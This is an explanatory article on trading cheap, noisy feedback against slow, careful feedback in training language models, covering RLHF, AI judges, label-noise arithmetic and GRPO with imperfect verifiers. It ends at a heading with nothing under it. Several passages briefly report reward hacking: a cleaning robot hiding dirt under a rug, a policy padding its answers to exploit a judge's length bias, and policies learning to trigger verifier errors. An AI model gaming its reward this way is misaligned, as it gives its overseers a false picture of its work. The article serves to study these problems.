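# Fast, cheap feedback versus slow, careful feedback in training AI systems

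## What is being traded, and why must it be traded at all?

In machine learning, feedback is information about how good a system's output was, which a training procedure uses to change the system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict text from a vast corpus, without anyone judging their output. Feedback is used afterwards, when the model produces its own answers and something has to grade them. A computer program can grade millions of answers if they are of a kind it can check, whereas a specialist can grade almost anything but only a handful of items a day. Most developers choose a method between these two, and the choice affects what the model learns.

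The usual method is reinforcement learning, which runs as a loop. The model, called the policy in this role because it chooses among possible outputs, produces an output. Some source judges the output, and the judgement is turned into a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward outputs more likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

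R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from a simple form of this loop. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each. For a mathematics question, a program compared the final result with the known one. The algorithm then adjusted each answer's reward by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers and dividing by their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an adjusted reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every adjusted reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The policy gets only these numbers, with no explanation of why an answer was wrong.

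When a program checks the answers, as it did for R1-Zero, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older and needs an extra model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. The reward model then grades the policy's outputs during training, so the raters never see most of the outputs it grades. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the raters and supplies the comparisons or the reward itself. Anthropic introduced that term with a method in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written list of principles.

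A verifier is any automatic checker that turns an output into a reward, whether by matching answers, running software tests or having a language model grade it. Large training runs tend to combine several sources of reward. DeepSeek's full R1 model was trained on mathematics, code and logic with rewards from programs, and on general helpfulness with a reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a more recent system for training agents that also combines sources, using fixed rules and AI judges that grade against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer.

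### Four properties of feedback

People who call feedback "good" may mean that it is accurate, cheap, fast or detailed. Accuracy is how often a label (one recorded judgement) is right. Cost is the money or labour one label takes. Latency is the time between a behaviour and the update its feedback causes, including any time the label waits in a queue. Detail is how much one label conveys, which may be a single bit for right or wrong, a score for every step of a solution, or a written critique.

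Asking a rater for a sentence of reasons can add little work. As *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, a rater who has to choose between two answers must already have worked out why one is better. Standard reinforcement learning then discards most of this detail by combining critiques and separate scores into one reward. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) tries to recover what is lost by using the critique as extra information during training.

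An experiment in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) suggests how much detailed feedback helps. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote two kinds of feedback on the same answers: loose remarks like an ordinary user's and precise notes like a professional reviewer's. Training on the user-style remarks gave an average score on mathematics tests 2.5 points lower than training on the reviewer-style notes, though still 5.8 points higher than before training. Since the same model wrote both kinds, the gap probably arose more because the user-style remarks were vague than because their writer knew less. Real users are also wrong more often than real reviewers, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of those errors.

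The table below gives rough orders of magnitude. The prices for crowd workers and large AI judges are based on Lambert, who estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI judgement costs under a cent. The expert row draws on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of professional tasks in which experts spent over an hour on average on each comparison of finished work. The other entries are estimates and could be out by a factor of ten.

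| Source | Accuracy | Cost per label | Latency | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Very high on what it checks, none on the rest | Far below a cent | Under a second to minutes | One bit, or one per test |
| Small AI judge | Moderate | Far below a cent | About a second | Score or short critique |
| Large AI judge | Moderate to high | Up to a cent, more for long work | Seconds to minutes | Score, step scores or critique |
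| User's click | Low | Almost nothing | Seconds to give, days or weeks to reach training | One bit |
| Crowd worker | Moderate | $1 to $10 | Days to weeks | One comparison, perhaps a reason |
| Expert | High, with real disagreement | $10s to $100s | Days to weeks | Full critique |
| Real-world outcome | Highest in principle, hard to trace to one output | From nothing extra to the price of a trial | Days to years | Usually one number |

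Accuracy depends on the question as much as on the source, which the accuracy column doesn't show. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, an AI grader matched human raters on 96% of pass-or-fail criteria. In GDPval, the automated grader had to pick the better of two whole pieces of work, and it matched experts 66% of the time.

Cheaper feedback isn't always less accurate. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, for predicting which of two websites people prefer, a reward model with enough training data from that domain can be both cheaper to run and more accurate than a general-purpose AI judge. But someone has to collect that data first. A program that checks answers is the only feedback source near the top on accuracy, cost and latency together, and it works only on tasks where it can recognise a right answer.

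### Why experts cannot judge everything

Reinforcement learning works by trial, and every trial needs a grade. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. A sum can be checked quickly, but a legal brief or a financial model can easily take an hour. At an hour per answer, grading 5.3 million answers would take more than 2,600 years of full-time work. At Lambert's prices, that many labels would cost between $5 million and $53 million from human raters and less than $53,000 from an AI judge.

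Small runs have the same problem. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots on 2,304 graded attempts, very few by current standards. If one expert spent an hour grading each attempt, the work would take more than a working year. The attempts came in six rounds of 384, and the planner's weights were fixed during each round, so training would have stopped six times to wait for the expert. A team of experts would shorten the wait but would not cost less. They could not grade the attempts in advance either, because the attempts in a later round do not exist until the earlier rounds have changed the planner.

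*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this difficulty scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The user wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. These signals mostly track the real goal, but the robot could satisfy both by hiding a mess under the rug.

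Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a formal version of the problem. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. It could learn from the labelled episodes alone, but very slowly. The goal is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, for instance by finding easily obtained signals that predict the true reward and learning when those predictions hold. Amodei and colleagues hoped that rare but reliable checks would also discourage a cleaning robot from hiding dirt under the rug, because hiding dirt breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward. This depends on the checks being thorough enough to find the hidden dirt.

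A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a working system for simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment, so that the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, predicted the choice:

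P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one. If the first clip's total is higher by 2, the rater is predicted to choose it 88% of the time. The policy trained on the predicted rewards without waiting for the contractors' answers. Meanwhile, the contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour, and their answers were used to update the reward model.

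The saving was large, since the 5,500 comparisons on Atari covered roughly half a per cent of the policy's 50 million time steps. Christiano and colleagues priced the human labour at about $36 and the computing at about $25. On the robot tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The Atari results were less consistent. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

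This approach became the core of RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) states its premise that, with each added label, a reward model's errors on new cases should shrink faster than the policy's own would, because judging outputs is easier to learn than producing them. However, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One policy learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

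"Scalable oversight" has since taken on a broader meaning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists two problems under the term: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some outputs are too complex for people to evaluate well. Recent theory concentrates on the second. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) concerns tasks that people can't directly understand, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says the standard assumption is that the judgement is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. A bigger budget helps with the first problem but may not help with the second, because careful labels can't be bought when people can't evaluate the outputs well.

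### Two kinds of error

Imagine two teachers marking essays. The first is tired and gives the wrong mark one time in ten, regardless of what the essay says. The second is alert but marks long essays too generously. Over a year, the first teacher's errors largely cancel out, and the better writers end up with the higher average marks. The second teacher's marks still favour long essays no matter how many are marked, and pupils who notice will start to pad their writing.

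The first teacher makes random errors, which don't depend on any feature of the output except whether it is right. The second makes systematic errors, which also depend on some other feature of the output or on the question. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors by assuming that raters choose by coin flip in a tenth of comparisons, but a constant error rate can't correct for a rater's preference for longer answers. The two kinds of error also affect a policy in training differently, because the policy can learn to pad its answers just as the pupils do.

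Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The comparison may hold, but "little bias" understates the bias in human labels. Lambert's own list of rater biases includes giving undue weight to an answer's opening words and preferring agreement, flattery, length and certain formatting.

Developers can correct for some systematic errors. Many AI judges favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* runs every comparison twice with the sides swapped. DeepSeek ran its judge four times, with the order random each time, and averaged the results. Unlike the order, the length of an answer is under the policy's control, so a bias toward length can become an exploitable error, meaning one that rewards wrong outputs and that the policy can learn to trigger. DeepSeek dealt with length separately,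 by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its data at comparable lengths.

Careful feedback also contains errors of both kinds. GDPval's experts, who had an hour for each comparison, agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts erred independently, each would be right about 82% of the time. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on skills for medical research agents and gave the same rank to only 28 of them (37%). Narrower questions seem to help. Human raters in *MKA* agreed on 99.8% of its pass-or-fail criteria, although the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison.

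Some of the disagreement among raters may not be error. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters differ in values as well as in attention and skill. A reward model that treats them all as noisy copies of one person can end up serving the wrong population. High agreement does not prove accuracy either, because two experts who are both biased toward long answers will agree whenever that bias misleads them.

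## How many noisy labels are worth one careful label?

When a cheap source makes random errors, a developer can make up for them by buying more labels, and a short calculation gives the number. Suppose the labels are yes or no, such as whether an answer is right, and each comes out wrong with probability e. A model under test has a true error rate of r. It disagrees with a label either when the model is wrong and the label is right, which has probability r(1 − e), or when the model is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)e. Adding the two gives:

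observed disagreement = e + r(1 − 2e)

When e is 25%, two models with true error rates of 10% and 20% will disagree with the labels 30% and 35% of the time. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap is half as large. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the random-flip model in 1988. The models stay in the same order for any e below 50%. So with enough noisy labels, a learner that picks the model that agrees with them most often will do as well as it would with clean labels.

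How many are enough depends on the gap. Chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. Random flips shrink every gap by the factor 1 − 2e, which gives the exchange rate:

noisy labels per clean label = 1 / (1 − 2e)²

The same factor appears in the formal guarantee that Diochnos presents. If a learner chooses among H candidate models, one of which is perfect, then 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²) labels are enough to bring its true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 5% error target and 95% confidence, that comes to about 14,000 labels with almost no noise and 56,000 with a quarter of them wrong. Such guarantees cover the worst case and usually overstate what a learner needs, so the ratio is more useful than the totals. *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) proves that, for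 linear classifiers, even a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can't avoid the factor when the noise is as bad as the assumed limit allows.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Noisy labels per clean label | Noisy labels are better value below this share of the clean price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 81% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 25% | 4 | 25% |
| 34% | about 10 | about 10% |
| 40% | 25 | 4% |
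| 45% | 100 | 1% |

If a clean label costs $1 and a noisy one costs 10 cents, then at a 25% error rate, four noisy labels, costing 40 cents, are as useful as one clean label. The noisy labels give 2.5 times as much value per dollar, and they remain the better value until about 34% of them are wrong.

Real price gaps are often wider than ten to one. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human preference example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one, with AI-written text and an AI label, at one to two cents. Computing adds little to the cost of training. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), an hour on a rented processor at $1.75 was enough to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples.

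### Reading the error rate from disagreement

Developers seldom have clean labels to measure e against, but they can measure how often two raters agree. If two raters err independently and at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A equals (1 − e)² + e². Therefore 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², which is the factor in the exchange rate, and one clean label is worth 1/(2A − 1) labels from such raters.

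Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset contains human comparisons of chatbot answers, and its annotators agreed about 63% of the time. The formula gives an error rate of roughly 25%, so it would take nearly four of these labels to replace a clean one. It would take 2.4 labels from the GDPval experts, who agreed on 71% of comparisons. Even a careful label can therefore be worth much less than a clean one, and a developer who treats it as perfect will overpay. The calculation fails if raters share a bias.

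The four-to-one exchange rate also undervalues careful labels when the developer wants to measure something rare. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs contain a fault. A source that is wrong a quarter of the time will flag 27.5% of outputs, most of them false alarms, and random variation in the number of false alarms makes the true fault rate hard to estimate. One clean label is then worth about 17 noisy ones. The four-to-one rate is accurate when the quantity being measured is near one half.

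### Why more labels do not remove a bias

At the 130-to-1 price ratio in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, the flip formula implies that an AI judge would be good value even if it were right only 55% of the time. But the formula is a poor way to choose a judge, because it assumes that errors are random.

Systematic errors add a term that doesn't shrink. If a source is off by b on average, and its individual labels have variance s², then the mean squared error of an average of n labels is:

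mean squared error = b² + s²/n

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often users prefer a new model to an old one, and the true rate is near one half. A single yes/no label then has a variance of about 0.25. A cheap judge that overstates the new model's win rate by 5 percentage points has a squared bias, b², of 0.0025, however many labels it supplies. Unbiased careful labels reach the same error when 0.25/n = 0.0025, so 100 of them are as good as a million from the cheap judge. The number of careful labels needed falls to 25 if the judge's bias is 10 points and rises to 2,500 if it is 1 point.

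The right choice then depends on the budget. If the bias is still 5 points, and careful labels cost $1 each and cheap ones 10 cents, $50 buys either 50 careful labels, with a mean squared error of 0.005, or 500 cheap ones, with an error of 0.003. At $200, the error is 0.00125 with careful labels and 0.0026 with cheap ones. The two errors are equal at $90. Cheap labels with a bias should therefore give the lower error on small budgets, but their error should level off as the budget grows, and careful labels should then do better.

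Something similar happens when a model learns from labels whose error rate varies from one kind of question to another. Diochnos describes this as Massart noise, in which each question has its own probability of a flipped label, always below one half. The right answer still gets most of the labels on every question, but the learner is penalized little for mistakes on the hard ones. Where 45% of labels are wrong, a mistake raises the measured disagreement by only a tenth as much as it would with clean labels. If more than half the labels on some kind of question are wrong, additional labels reinforce the wrong answer.

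Diochnos also covers the worst case, in which an adversary controls a fraction of the training examples and can choose both the questions and the labels. An error below 5% can be guaranteed only if that fraction is below 4.8%. Otherwise, the adversary can pick a kind of case that makes up 5% of the honest data and submit it with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one. The learner then sees both labels equally often for those cases and cannot tell which is right, even with unlimited data. If labels are instead flipped at random, the problem is still solvable with 45% of them wrong, given a hundred times as much data.

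*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the training of reward models, reports what looks like this floor in practice. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while curated pairs kept improving the results. Bias might explain this, or the uncurated pairs may have mostly repeated what the model already knew.

### Label it again, or label something new?

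A developer with noisy raters can buy several labels for the same example and take a majority vote. If three raters are each wrong 25% of the time, and they err independently, labelling three different examples once each is a better use of the money. The majority vote is wrong 15.6% of the time, so it carries (1 − 2 × 0.156)² = 0.47 of the information in a clean label. The three single labels carry (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total.

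This comparison assumes that new examples are free. If they cost money, relabelling becomes better value, because it gets more from each example already paid for. By the same arithmetic, three votes per example are better value than one once an unlabelled example costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. A developer can generate another chatbot answer for a fraction of a cent, and should usually do that rather than relabel an old one. A robot's attempt at a task or a patient's scan may cost far more than one rater's opinion of it, in which case relabelling is better value.

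In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared buying several labels for each example with buying more examples and labelling each once. They used 12 standard datasets, hid the true labels, charged for labels with random errors, and trained decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes/no questions. In their main comparison, an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, each label had a 60% chance of being right, and relabelling meant buying five labels for each example. Relabelling did better on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth. The exchange rate predicts this, since five votes at that accuracy give about 1.7 times as much information per dollar as single labels.

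Their results with free examples fit the formula less well. On a dataset of mushrooms, when raters were right 80% of the time and the relabelling strategy had 50 examples to work with, new examples were better, as expected. When raters were right 60% of the time and it had 100 examples, relabelling was better even though new examples were free. This is probably because the formula assumes a learner that averages over its data efficiently, whereas a decision tree can split the data so finely that it fits individual wrong labels. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* similarly concludes that classifiers often do better with data labelled once, but that the better choice depends on how expressive the classifier is, how accurate the workers are and how large the budget is.

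Sheng and colleagues also compared ways to decide which examples deserve another label. With raters who were 60% accurate, relabelling every example in turn gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Concentrating on examples where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain gave 79.5%. A simpler rule, which relabelled the examples whose existing labels were most mixed, did worse than relabelling in turn. Under that rule, the extra labels kept going to a few contested examples, and never to those where the first three raters had made the same mistake.

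Later work mostly favours labelling more examples once over labelling fewer examples repeatedly. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares, in theory, labelling each example once with collecting enough votes to make every label almost certainly right. The two strategies need about the same total number of labels, with voting needing slightly more. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) removed one practical reason for repeated labelling, which is to identify bad workers by comparing their labels. Its method trains a model on single labels, estimates each worker's accuracy from how often they disagree with the model, and then trains again, giving more weight to the better workers' labels. Its theory favours single labels once workers are right more than about 82.5% of the time. In experiments on image datasets with a fixed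 budget and free images, labelling as many images as possible once each worked best.

Two studies use real annotators. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) is about predicting how a whole panel of raters will label emotions in dialogue. Spreading a fixed budget across many items beat concentrating it on a few in all 15 comparisons, and in one collection the first extra vote on an item improved predictions more than twice as much as the second. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), however, methods that relabelled selected items tended to beat methods that relied on the single best annotator.

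Whether one good rater beats a vote depends on how much the raters differ in accuracy. If three independent raters are right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, their majority vote is right 84.9% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone. Voting also doesn't correct biases that the raters share, and AI judges share many biases.

Repeated votes from one AI judge are an extreme case, because they remove only that judge's own inconsistency. Banerjee and colleagues asked their judge 32 times about each pair of answers. On the helpfulness data, a single vote matched the final majority 92% of the time. Judging took $1,053 of the $1,068 that the dataset cost, so one vote per pair would have cut the total by 95%, to about $50. If the judge's inconsistency was random, each label would have lost about 30% of its information.

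### Testing the trade in language models

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) was the first direct study of this tradeoff in large language models. It used yes/no versions of standard language tests, such as picking a sensible continuation of a story. The careful labels were the tests' own answers, at a notional $1 each. The weak labels cost 10 cents each and came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model first trained on 8,000 correct answers for the task. The stronger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on weak labels and then on careful ones, in proportions ranging from all weak to all careful.

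On average across five tests, spending everything on weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, which were too small to buy enough careful labels for the model to learn from. Between $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. The model learned roughly what the task was from the weak labels, and after that each extra dollar helped more when spent on careful labels. From $1,024 upwards, buying only careful labels worked best.

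The table below gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tests. In the second method, the prompt for each question included two worked examples. In the third, careful labels went to the questions on which the model was least certain after its first stage of training. The last column shows the share of labels, by number, that were weak in the best plan for the basic method.

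| Budget | Basic method | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels make up a smaller share of the spending than of the label count. With a budget of $257, 90% of the labels are weak, but about half the money goes to careful ones. At $1,025, 30% of the labels are weak and they account for only about 4% of the spending, so this row is close to the all-careful regime.

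Uncertainty sampling added two points at a budget of $257 and did not help at other budgets. That gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and the method delays careful labelling until the first stage of training ends. Putting two examples in the prompt helped more, by as much as five points, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were weak or careful. A fourth method, which rewarded the model for confident answers during training on weak labels, brought no improvement. With a $5 budget, the only workable method was to put weakly labelled examples in the prompt without training the model, which gave 58%.

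The weak labels were better value at small budgets but then stopped helping, which matches the budget calculation for a biased source. If their errors had been purely random, the same source would have been better value at every budget. A small model's mistakes are concentrated on questions that are hard for it, so a larger model trained on enough of its labels can learn some of those mistakes. When Mallen and Belrose used a better labeller, Qwen-1.5 4B, weak labels alone achieved more and the mixed regime became less pronounced. Changing the price of weak labels made little difference to the pattern.

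Mallen and Belrose then varied the size of the stronger model on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. For Llama-3 8B, even 1,024 careful labels did not reliably bring out the model's knowledge. For Llama-3 70B, 256 were enough to bring out most of it. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service would accept. As models grow, fewer careful labels are enough, so there is less reason to buy weak ones. The evidence from GPT-4o-mini, the largest model, is weak because OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions and its training service may differ in other ways.

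These experiments concern what Mallen and Belrose call elicitation, in which the model already has most of the relevant knowledge and mainly needs the labels to identify which task to perform. A few dozen correct examples can be enough for that. The tradeoff between the number of labels and their accuracy may be different when the model has to learn something new from them. All the tasks had yes/no answers, and none of the models came near the 99% accuracy that some uses require.

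### Equal budgets with preference data

Preference labels are noisier than test answers, and two studies from 2026 examine how well a small or cheap set of them can train a model. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 human comparisons from HH-RLHF to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that used a language model's internal activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe then labelled about 50,000 further pairs. They trained the language model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour preferred answers without a separate reward model.

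In four of five cases, an AI judge preferred the probe-labelled model to one trained directly on the same 500 human labels. The margin was 47% to 29% for the largest model, Qwen 3 14B, with the rest ties, but only 38.0% to 37.6% for Gemma 3 4B. Galatolo and Beloucif then added more human labels for direct training and reported that it overtook probe labelling somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. Their figures support this for four of the five models, but for Gemma, direct training was already ahead at 1,000.

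The probe agreed with the human labels only about 60% of the time. If those labels were perfect and the probe's errors random, 25 probe labels would replace one human label, and 50,000 probe labels would be worth 2,000 human labels, which is within the observed range. The match is probably luck, because the human labels are far from perfect and the probe applies one fixed rule, which makes its errors systematic. The training method's tolerance for noise also matters. In a test with the smallest model, Galatolo and Beloucif used label smoothing, a setting that makes DPO allow for some labels being wrong. The share of comparisons the model lost to one trained on all 50,000 original labels fell from 63% to 33%, mostly because more comparisons ended in ties.

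Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar budgets. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one or the other and had an AI judge compare the results with reference answers. From $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or, in some cases, declined. On general helpfulness, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data.

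This is the pattern to expect when cheap data helps only up to a limit, though the limit was higher than many people would guess. The synthetic examples also contained different conversations and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, and an AI judge may favour text that resembles its own. Small amounts of careful data could also do harm. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries started at 41%, fell to 20% after training on $300 of human examples, and passed its starting point only after about 6,000 examples, or $7,800.

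Human data was not always high quality either. SHP is one of the datasets, and its preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, which also reflect humour and visibility. Models trained on it performed worse than they had before that training, and filtering the data did not close the gap with the best human dataset.

The evidence on mixtures is less consistent. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and on average no split beat the better source alone. A mixture did better in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*. On all four financial and medical tasks, a small model trained on 200 human labels and 800 from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, beat one trained on 600 human labels. Zhang and colleagues counted labels, not dollars, so any savings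 would have depended on the prices. Much of the gain came from choosing which questions went to people. When those questions were chosen at random, the mixture did slightly worse than 1,000 human labels on three tasks and fell further behind on the fourth, a medical exam.

On that exam, GPT-3.5's labels were often wrong. Training on 1,000 of them gave an accuracy of 47%, and replacing a random 200 with human labels raised it to 64%. The human labels also improved GPT-3.5's own labels, from 51% to 59% accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues put the most similar ones into its prompt as worked examples. Mallen and Belrose used their careful labels last in training, when they could correct what the model had learned from the weak ones. Banerjee and colleagues instead combined two separately made datasets in a single run. Even when 95% of the budget went to human data, the synthetic examples outnumbered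 the human ones by more than six to one.

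## How much random error in the reward can reinforcement learning tolerate?

The exchange rate between noisy and clean labels applies to a model that learns from a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers, and the effect of the verifier's mistakes depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. The usual algorithm for training against a verifier is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

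Suppose the verifier rewards a wrong answer with probability p, the false-positive rate, and fails to reward a right one with probability q, the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns p on average and a right one earns 1 − q. If the true reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = p + (1 − p − q) × true reward

Every answer gets the leading p, so subtracting the group average removes it. This leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − p − q, which statisticians call Youden's index. A verifier that rewards all answers more often therefore does no harm, as long as the gap between how often it rewards right answers and wrong ones stays the same. When p and q both equal e, J is the same 1 − 2e that set the exchange rate for labels.

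Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies over a whole training run. If w is the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong, their equation for its rate of change is:

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, the wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, random errors therefore slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Their equation also implies that a policy that never answers a question correctly can't learn to do so, even from a perfect verifier.

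GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so noise doesn't scale the signal by exactly J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the scaling is exact in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division. In ordinary GRPO, the signal is also multiplied by the standard deviation of the true rewards divided by that of the noisy ones, and this second factor can matter more than J.

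### A rule checker and an AI judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J is about 0.90. An AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

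The table applies the formulas to these rates. It shows how strongly GRPO favours right answers over wrong ones, on average, as a fraction of how strongly it would with a perfect verifier.

| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Rule checker | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 55% | 28% |

The judge does worst on hard questions. When only 5% of answers are right, only 12% of the answers it rewards are right. The rule checker does worst on easy questions, where most of the answers it scores zero are actually right. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, going from 20% to 80% right would take about 13% more steps with the rule checker than with a perfect verifier, and 2.1 times as many with the judge. Going from 5% to 50% with the judge would take nearly three times as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

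These figures treat the judge's errors as random, but in practice a policy may learn to trigger some of them, which can stop or reverse its progress.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows p and q can undo the distortion by replacing each reward r with (r − p)/J, which Cai and colleagues call the backward correction. With the AI judge's rates, a rewarded answer would count as 1.32 and an unrewarded one as −0.67. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. However, the two values differ by 1/J, so a single verdict from a poor verifier causes a very large update.

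The correction has no effect if GRPO's usual normalization follows it, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after the normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO or replace the noisy standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one.

Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the updates so that on average they point in the same direction as they would with clean rewards. To estimate the rate during training, the team sends about 10% of the answers that the rule checker rejects to a small verifier model. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains over a plain rule-based reward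 were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tested their version with reward models whose error rates were unknown. To estimate those rates, they set aside about 1,500 grade-school problems with known answers and made half the answers wrong. Correcting for the estimated rates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another. Gains on programming tasks were 1.5 points or less.

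The reward model with the higher J, 0.59 against 0.46, gave worse policies before correction, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But El Mansouri and colleagues measured the rates on artificially edited answers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder or easier to catch. The correction also adds no information. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of rates for all questions, p cancels again, and the correction only multiplies the reward's part of the update by 1/J, which helps a slow run catch up within a fixed number of steps.

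Estimating the rates takes careful labels, and more of them when the verifier is worse. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound implies that about 880 right and 880 wrong answers are enough to estimate J to within 20% with 95% confidence when J is 0.5. When J is 0.25, about 3,500 of each are enough.

### What happens when experimenters flip the rewards

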